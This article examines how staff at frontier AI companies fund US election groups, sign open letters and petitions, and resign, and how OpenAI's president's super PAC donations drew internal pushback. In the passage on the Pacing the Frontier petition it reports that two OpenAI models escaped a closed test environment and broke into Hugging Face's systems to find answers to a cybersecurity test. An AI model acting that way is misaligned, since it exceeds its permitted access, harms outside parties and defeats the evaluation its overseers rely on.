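# Political action by employees of AI companies and its effect on the companies' positions on regulation

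## Who pays for AI politics in the United States, and through which bodies?

Some researchers, engineers and other staff at AI companies try to influence how governments regulate the technology they build. They give money to candidates and political groups, sign open letters, press their own executives and sometimes resign. Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States, largely because US law requires many political donations to be disclosed. Most of these staff work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

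Two networks with opposing aims on AI regulation spent a combined total of more than $110 million in the midterm elections of November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Leading the Future, which favours light national rules, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, put its own spending at more than $63 million. Those are large sums for a single issue, though the crypto industry's group, Fairshake, spent $166 million in the same elections.

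### The rules in dispute

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the fights so far have been about state laws. Four bills come up again and again:

- SB 1047 was a California bill of 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and face suits by the state over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
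- SB 53, California's narrower successor, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but allows 72 hours for reporting a serious incident against California's 15 days, as the trade publication The Paypers summarised the two laws in November 2026.
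- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Preemption means that a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. It could replace state laws with tougher federal ones, or remove them and put nothing in their place.

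The Leading the Future and Public First networks are closer on federal preemption of state AI laws than their advertising suggests. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants one national framework but does not oppose state laws as such, and he pointed to its support for the RAISE Act. Yet CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) also reported that the group spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, in large part because he had pushed for a tougher version of that act. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the act's reporting duties and penalties before she signed it. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, has fought attempts at preemption but told CNBC he would accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law.

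### One engineer with $100,000

Suppose a research engineer at a frontier AI developer wants to put $100,000 of her savings into the 2026 elections. She can give because she is a US citizen; federal law bars foreign nationals from giving unless they are permanent residents. She has four channels, which differ in how much they accept, who controls the spending and who learns of the donation. The dollar limits come from *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes who gave what to federal campaigns and political committees.

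| Channel | Most she can give | Who decides how to spend it | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct campaign donation | $3,500 per candidate per election, so $7,000 for a primary and a general | The candidate's campaign | Her name, address, occupation and employer, once she passes $200 |
| Company PAC | $5,000 a year | The company | The same |
| Super PAC | No limit | The committee's managers | The same |
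| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No limit | The nonprofit's leaders | Usually nothing |

Direct campaign donations, also called hard money, are the simplest. The FEC raised the cap for this cycle from $3,300 to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 per candidate for the primary and general elections combined. Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that the new cap ran only until election day, November 3, 2026. The commission adjusts it for inflation in odd-numbered years. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the limit on a donor's total giving to all candidates, so the engineer could give the full $7,000 to 14 candidates and have $2,000 left. She could not give the whole $100,000 to one candidate, but a hundred colleagues giving the maximum would bring that candidate $700,000.

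An employee can give much less to a company PAC than to a super PAC. Companies may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, so many set up a company PAC, legally called a "separate segregated fund", and ask employees to contribute. Anthropic registered AnthroPAC in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the PAC would give to both parties. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also have company PACs, while Nvidia has none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

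A company may ask its stockholders, executives and salaried professionals for PAC contributions at any time, according to the FEC's training course *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 1* (2025). The course gives engineers as an example of salaried professionals, so at an AI developer this group probably includes most of the technical staff. The company may ask rank-and-file employees only twice a year, by mail to their homes, with a bank or law firm as an intermediary to keep donors anonymous. It may not ask former employees unless they own stock, so it usually could not ask an engineer who had resigned over its politics.

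Every request for a contribution to a company's political action committee (PAC) must state the PAC's political purpose and the employee's right to refuse without reprisal. The company may suggest an amount, but it may not set a minimum or reimburse contributors through bonuses. It may pay the PAC's running costs and, under the federal regulation *Separate segregated funds* in the eCFR, control the PAC. The regulation allows the company to let contributing members choose the candidates but does not require it to, so an engineer who gives $5,000 could easily find that it went to someone she would vote against. The PAC can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, which makes it more useful for gaining access to politicians than for funding advertising.

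Super PACs may collect unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, provided they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate their advertising with them, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. Leading the Future is a super PAC that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others have funded since its launch in August 2025. It works through two affiliates, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Meta announced plans for its own super PACs, aimed at state-level races, with $20 million for one in California and $45 million for another called the American Technology Excellence Project.

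Tech employees, labour unions and parents supplied the starting money for Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, put the group's initial funds at about $5 million, with a goal of $15 million. The engineer's $100,000 would be 2% of that $5 million but about 0.2% of what Leading the Future spent, and she would not choose which races either group funded.

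She could get that control by starting a committee herself. A super PAC needs a treasurer, a bank account and a registration form within ten days of passing $1,000. Dream NYC, a super PAC that backed Bores, had a single donor in 2025, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic who gave $50,000. She could also buy advertisements in her own name without a committee. According to the FEC's *Other filers*, she would only need to stay independent of the campaign, include the required disclaimers and report the spending once it passes $250 for an election.

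Disclosure can come late in all of these cases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May 2026, but the filings that disclosed the donation came out only in mid-July (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). By then, Bores had already lost the June primary in New York, the most expensive AI contest of the year.

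Efforts to trace political money usually end at a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, because the identities of its large donors generally aren't public (Chung 2025). These nonprofits are named after the section of the tax code that covers "social welfare" organisations. The US tax agency, the IRS, lets them lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as electioneering isn't their primary activity. Most people in the field take that to mean less than half of spending, but the limit may be stricter. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a legal analysis for Congress, describes a 2024 appeals court ruling that a group can fail the test by having any substantial purpose outside social welfare. Nobody yet knows how much the ruling will affect election spending.

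Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the pro-safeguards network, is tied to three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), from the newsletter HR NEWS.

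A nonprofit that pays directly for advertisements urging people to elect or defeat a candidate must still name donors who gave more than $200 to further that kind of spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019) explains that the FEC applied this rule only to money given for a particular advertisement until a federal court rejected that reading in 2018. According to the FEC's summary of the case, an appeals court later agreed.

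Nonprofits can still get around the requirement in two ways. A nonprofit can pass money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor, as Defending Our Values did when it disclosed $50,000 from Public First Action. Or the nonprofit can avoid telling people how to vote. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* describes a Public First Action campaign that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards, which does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

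If the engineer gave her $100,000 to Public First Action, her colleagues would probably never know. Carson told CNBC that the group had received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but did not say how many or how much. Any total of employee giving drawn from FEC records is therefore a minimum, and I would not trust anyone's guess about how much it leaves out.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, needs four of its six commissioners to act and has had too few since May 2025. Its staff still collect and publish donor reports, but CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported that it cannot open investigations, issue fines or write rules, and that its backlog grew from 154 to 307 cases in a year. The seats were still vacant in December, when Political Wire's *Federal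 Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that dozens of cases will probably end in dismissal. If a manager pressured our engineer to fund the company PAC, she could file a complaint, but for now the FEC could not investigate it.

### What "employee-funded" can mean

People use "employee-funded" for two different things. Staff supply the money AnthroPAC gives to candidates, but Anthropic set it up, and members of Congress receive its gifts as Anthropic's. Dream NYC was employee-funded in 2025 because one researcher chose to give it $50,000. Gifts like that express the giver's own politics, and the giver is free to back a candidate whom the employer or its president opposes.

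Legally, an executive's personal gift is the same as any other employee's and doesn't count as the company's money. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Leading the Future $25 million of his own money in 2026, but in practice most people treat the gift as OpenAI's. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the funding of the two networks to executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, while CNBC's headline was about what "AI companies" want for their millions. There is some basis for treating such a gift as the company's, because a president helps set the company's position on regulation, and a legislator who sees his name on a filing will draw conclusions about the company. But doing so also assigns to a few thousand employees a view that many of them may reject.

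Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, and Anthropic (2026) stated that none of it may be used to influence an election. Amodei's $1 million came with no such restriction. Until April 2026, many news outlets, including Transformer, assumed the company's money would pay for campaign advertising. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

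The FEC has made clear that super PACs may not accept contributions from federal contractors, although the ban does not cover state and local elections. Under FEC rules, a contractor's employees may still give from their own funds, and the company may run a PAC, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* explains. Money from individuals therefore matters more when a developer has government contracts, because it is about the only money connected with the company that can lawfully reach a federal race.

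The disclosure forms add to the confusion because they list each donor's employer. Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker*, a public database, uses that field to group individual donations by company. This is a sensible way to track political giving by AI staff, but a company president's millions and a junior engineer's $250 can appear under the same company label even when they gave to opposite sides.

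## How did AI staff begin to act on regulation, and what do they do besides giving money?

Staff at AI companies organised against a military contract before they campaigned for any law. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The letter circulated inside Google until the New York Times published it. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told staff it would let the contract lapse, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

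Later campaigns borrowed the methods of the Maven campaign but had quite different goals, and news reports tend to treat them as one movement. For example, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) covers letters about the Pentagon, a petition about the speed of AI development and OpenAI's shifts on state bills as a single uprising. Of the actions below, only the September 2024 statement backed a particular bill.

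| Date | Action | Addressed to | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter | AI companies | Freedom to speak about risks |
| September 2024 | Statement for SB 1047 | California's governor | Regulation |
| February 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" letter | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Military work |
| March 2026 | Brief supporting Anthropic | A federal court | Military work |
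| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" petition | US government | Pace of development |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation | The public and other staff | Pace of development |
| September 2026 | Coalition of Concerned AI Staff | Staff at AI companies | Companies' safety commitments |

### The two letters of 2024

Thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have little duty to disclose them, so staff are among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet. Whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers weren't illegal.

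They asked companies to commit to four things:

- Companies would not ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding pay that people had already earned.
- Staff would get an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Staff could raise concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

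Eleven of the letter's signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Seven gave their names, and all of them except Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind had already left the company concerned. All four signers still at OpenAI were anonymous, which lends some support to the letter's point about retaliation.

Platformer complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. That's a fair complaint, though people bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily answer it.

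The signers had asked for a way to reach somebody outside the company. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and had recently formed a safety committee, but neither provided this, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the committee.

In June 2024, shortly after the letter, a California Assembly committee recommended strengthening the whistleblower protections already in SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) explains that under the bill employees could have told the attorney general or labour commissioner about any model capable of critical harm, even if no one had broken a law. The letter probably wasn't the only reason for the recommendation, which also followed Vox's report that OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements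 or forfeit stock.

The veto blocked those protections, but a year later California enacted SB 53, which includes a version of what thirteen people had asked companies to grant voluntarily. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law protects people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models.

On September 9, 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a second letter, this one supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain or help attackers hit critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed the bill,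 arguing that it would slow innovation.

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers on the first day, while Axios reported around 120. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 of them worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former staff and people whose employers didn't oppose the bill, such as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. Some signed anonymously.

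The total number of signatures overstates how many employees were defying their employers. Anthropic employees risked little by signing, since Dario Amodei had written in August that the amended bill could meaningfully reduce serious risks, though parts of it still concerned him. The 15 people at OpenAI were publicly contradicting their employer, a few months after it had backed down over the non-disparagement agreements. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

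### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 staff again took up the Pentagon's use of AI, the issue in Project Maven. Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitors, wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter urged their own leaders to refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

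The letter was also a tool for coordination. Its writers thought the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026). The public count of signatures was meant to remove that uncertainty.

The number of signers rose quickly. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gave an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By February 28 the counts were 573 and 93, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) on Mr Branding, a minor blog. The organisers checked that signers were current employees, which kept the total meaningful, and let them withhold their names from the public, which lowered the risk of signing.

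More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote privately to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

The Pentagon still labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limits its work with military contractors. Staff kept signing the open letter afterwards, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the total at almost 1,000.

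Anthropic sued on March 9. The same day, a group of Google and OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a lawsuit offer the court their arguments. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signers, including Dean. They argued that the designation was an "improper and arbitrary use of power" with serious consequences for the industry (Business Today, *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government*, 2026). They signed in a personal capacity (trade article *AI Rivals Unite*), so the brief did not commit Google or OpenAI to anything.

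These episodes are weak evidence that AI staff want more regulation, although people sometimes cite them for that. Somebody who dislikes AI regulation could have signed both the letter, which asked companies to limit what they sell to the state, and the brief, which asked a court to limit what the state may do to a company.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest action so far to unite staff of rival AI companies came on July 28, 2026. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers,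 told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Just before this, a security breach had alarmed people at all the labs. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

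The petition went to the government because companies say they can't solve this problem among themselves. A lab that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, and labs that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the public list on the first day. Of its 1,134 signers, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Among them, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list had grown to 1,324 signers when Willison wrote about it a few days later.

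Company leaders also supported the petition. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signers agreed on less than the total suggests. Some left comments beside their names, and these point in several directions:

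- David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- Jeremy Hadfield at Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous and wanted the option in reserve.
- Francesca Surraco, also at Anthropic, called for binding regulation now.
- Joshua Achiam at OpenAI hoped that any tools for governing AI would not be "expansive or excessive".

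The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter's drafters for separating preparation from action and for not naming the worst dangers, because this let more people sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the drafters had conceded too much. He objected especially to the opening, which presents AI as likely, but not certain, to be beneficial. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commute.

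I think both are right that the drafters won broad support by keeping the petition vague. The petition is therefore good evidence that many insiders are worried, but it is hard to infer from it which law, if any, they would support.

Soon afterwards, in early September, the sponsors of the main state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, urged the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They also wanted independent verification, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office. The legislators were asking the industry for the kind of mechanism that staff had requested from the federal government. Wiener's office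 tied the call to new reports about the Hugging Face breach, so the staff petition may have had little influence on it.

### A resignation and a coalition

Jacob Coxon signed the petition as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on September 8, he quit the team that trains the company's base models and explained why on X. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its own capabilities. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought both prioritized beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

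By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, meaning become his to keep. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value.

Researchers had quit in public before. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left with a letter about a world "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that Coxon's message wasn't new either. Timing probably explains part of the difference in attention, because the Hugging Face breach had given the public a concrete example of models escaping control. The lost equity may have helped too, because it weakened the usual charge that AI insiders talk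 up the danger to sell the product.

The episode stood out because current employees backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele at OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. All three had signed the July petition, which is worded more cautiously.

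In a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, a dozen employees described encrypted chats, office messaging channels and private dinners where staff of several companies discussed how to organise. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Some staff urged their top executives to pause development. Others joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

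Executives acted within days of Coxon's resignation. Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On September 12 Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed. Amodei had already signed the petition in July, and Altman had talked about slowing down then, so the resignation probably didn't change their minds, though it may have hurried them into saying more.

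Senators Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, were among those calling for investigations and regulatory action. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a dedicated AI agency.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon had also urged other staff to rethink their work. Two days after he quit, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, offered them an alternative to leaving by announcing the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers jointly hold companies to their existing safety commitments. She asked people who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Unlike an open letter, a coalition can check months later whether a company did what it promised, although this one is too new to have shown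 that it will.

### What an action costs and how many people it can show

Employees give up the most when they resign. Coxon gave up his equity and his access, so he can no longer see what Anthropic is building or object in meetings. A person can resign only once per employer, and a resignation doesn't show how many colleagues agree, which is why the posts by Hubinger and the others mattered so much.

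Signing is usually far less risky, but the risk depends on the employer's position. The 15 OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 took a real risk, while the 533 Anthropic signers of the July petition had their chief executive's name on the same list. Still, nearly a quarter of all the petition's signers hid their names, so some staff evidently saw a danger in supporting even a statement their own leaders had signed.

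Signature counts are easy to misread, because readers rarely know how many people could have signed. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reprinted, divided each company's early signers of the petition by the number of people who list that company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google's AI staff, or about 4% overall.

Those headcounts are rough and include sales staff and recruiters. The other 96% may have disagreed, never heard of the petition, or preferred not to sign anything. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate, which probably matters more to a company than the total. General requests also attract more signatures than specific ones. About 120 people endorsed a specific bill in 2024, and more than ten times as many endorsed a general request two years later. The industry grew a lot in between, so the wording explains only part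 of the increase.

How many employees need to take part depends on whom they are trying to persuade. A judge weighs the arguments in a brief, so 37 well-qualified signers were plenty. A legislator may be more impressed by staff who contradict their employer's lobbyists, while an executive has to worry about who might leave.

Pressure inside a company can be the most direct kind, because it reaches the people who set policy without going through the press. It is also the hardest to measure, because meetings and message threads have no list of signers and outsiders mostly depend on what unnamed employees tell reporters. Staff who speak up internally can still be fired over how they handle confidential information, which is the reason OpenAI gave for firing three people in October 2026. When OpenAI's staff objected to their president's donations to Leading the Future, much of the argument took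 place in internal meetings and messages.

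## What happened at OpenAI over its president's donations?

The public learned the outcome of that argument on September 30, 2026, when the New York Times reported that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, would not give Leading the Future the second $25 million it was expecting from them. Brockman had told OpenAI staff in June, in a message on the company's internal Slack, but he never announced it publicly. Two days after the Times report, Lovely (2026) described internal Slack messages in the Semafor article *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* and credited the staff for the couple's decision.

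I think that headline is mostly right, but the dates complicate it, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps in the story than for others.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches | The group's announcement |
| September 12, 2025 | The Brockmans give $25 million | FEC filing |
| February 12, 2026 | OpenAI tells staff it will not fund such groups | Company memo, which its author discussed on the record |
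| By March 31, 2026 | The second $25 million falls due and does not arrive | The group's own forecast and press reports |
| May 2026 | Staff confront OpenAI's policy chief | One unnamed employee |
| June 1, 2026 | OpenAI distances itself from the group | Public statement |
| June 11, 2026 | Brockman tells staff he has no plans to give more | Leaked Slack message |
| July 2026 | Staff say they are funding a rival group | Press reports |
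| September 30, 2026 | The public learns of Brockman's decision | The leaked June message |

### Where Leading the Future came from

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In its announcement, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep AI's benefits from the public, along with the politicians who back them. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. It listed Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity as supporters.

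Its two leaders, the Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto and the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, said they wanted "sensible guardrails", not deregulation, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. They were blunter with the Wall Street Journal, describing "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of rules, and promising to be "the counterforce" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). The two statements are compatible if you think one light federal law is the sensible guardrail and most state bills are the patchwork.

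OpenAI itself was not on the list of supporters, but two of its executives were involved at the beginning. They were Brockman and Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who runs OpenAI's lobbying and policy work. Obsolete, a newsletter that Lovely also writes, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of early conversations in 2025 in which the two men and Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, discussed the need for policies friendly to the industry.

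How much Lehane did after that is disputed. WIRED reported that he helped set up the group. Lehane told the magazine that he had no part in its daily decisions and had given it no feedback since the launch. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that he "was consulted" at the start. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to co-lead the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, but I would not put much weight on a rumour just because nobody denied it.

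Leading the Future copied the model of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and Vlasto was already Fairshake's spokesman. Obsolete says Lehane had organised an earlier crypto super PAC during the 2022 midterms.

In 2025 the company and the group also wanted much the same policies. As Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed as part of a larger bill and the Senate then removed. A member of Congress who thought the group was OpenAI's political arm would have had little reason to notice a difference between their positions.

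### The $25 million that arrived and the $25 million that didn't

The first donation is the best-documented event because it appears in a filing on which false statements carry legal penalties. The super PAC Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $12.5 million from Greg Brockman and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman, both received on September 12, 2025. It gives his employer as OpenAI and his occupation as president and co-founder. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, Perplexity gave $100,000, and there were no other donors. The Brockmans therefore supplied about half of the money the super PAC raised in its first four and a half months.

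No filing records the promised second $25 million, because super PACs report donations when they receive them. The promise is known mainly from the super PAC itself, which told the New York Times in February 2026 that the money would come in the first quarter, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). None of it arrived in the first or second quarter.

Filings also can't show whether OpenAI's own money reached some other part of the network. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 across all its super PACs and nonprofits. The three federal super PACs disclosed about $51 million, excluding transfers among them. Some of the remaining $74 million or so may have been promised but not yet paid, perhaps including the Brockmans' second instalment. Some was presumably in Build American AI, the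 nonprofit arm, which doesn't disclose its donors. Leading the Future says OpenAI has never funded any part of it, which may be true, but no public record can confirm it.

In February the donations became a public problem for OpenAI. Brockman discussed them in an interview with WIRED, along with a further $25 million that he and Anna had given to MAGA Inc., the super PAC supporting President Trump. His largest previous political gift had been $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which summarises the interview. At the time, an online campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over the money given to MAGA Inc.

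Some OpenAI employees were uneasy about the donations too. They accepted that the company had to deal with politicians but thought the amounts were well beyond what the business needed. Brockman answered that people at the company had never agreed on everything.

He also told WIRED that he gave in support of OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures". OpenAI said the gifts were personal. These positions are hard to reconcile, and Teddy Schleifer, who covers political money for the New York Times, thought the ambiguity was the attraction. He wrote that when an executive gives in a personal capacity, "you can have it both ways", because the company can disown the gift or take credit for it as convenient.

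### Lehane's memo

On February 12, the same week Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, Lehane wrote to OpenAI's staff. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane told them OpenAI would not make similar donations any time soon, either to political action committees or to 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Employees remained free to "express their ideological beliefs in terms of who they support". Lehane confirmed the policy to CNN, explaining that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending and thought AI policy should stand above party politics.

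OpenAI's first reason for staying out was to avoid funding a group it couldn't control, but this worked out badly. People in Washington still largely associated the company with the super PAC because OpenAI's president had supplied half the group's early money, and the company didn't have the influence it would have had as a donor.

The memo's reasoning implied that Brockman was expressing his beliefs like any other employee, which suited the company in February. By July, the same reasoning also applied to staff who were funding the other side.

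### Why staff came to mind so much

Much of the irritation seems to have come from people confusing OpenAI with Leading the Future. Roon, a well-known pseudonymous OpenAI employee on X, wrote that it was "definitely a mistake" to equate the group with OpenAI's global affairs team, since the two held "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted, because OpenAI's top executives paid for it. Both could easily have been right, since the company's published positions clearly differed from the group's, but congressional aides could still have judged OpenAI's views by what its executives funded.

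Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, went further, writing that, as he understood it, the group would not exist in its current form without Lehane and that Lehane could still end it. He asked anyone who knew better to correct him, and nobody did. I don't read much into silence on X, but the post shows what a well-informed former colleague believed.

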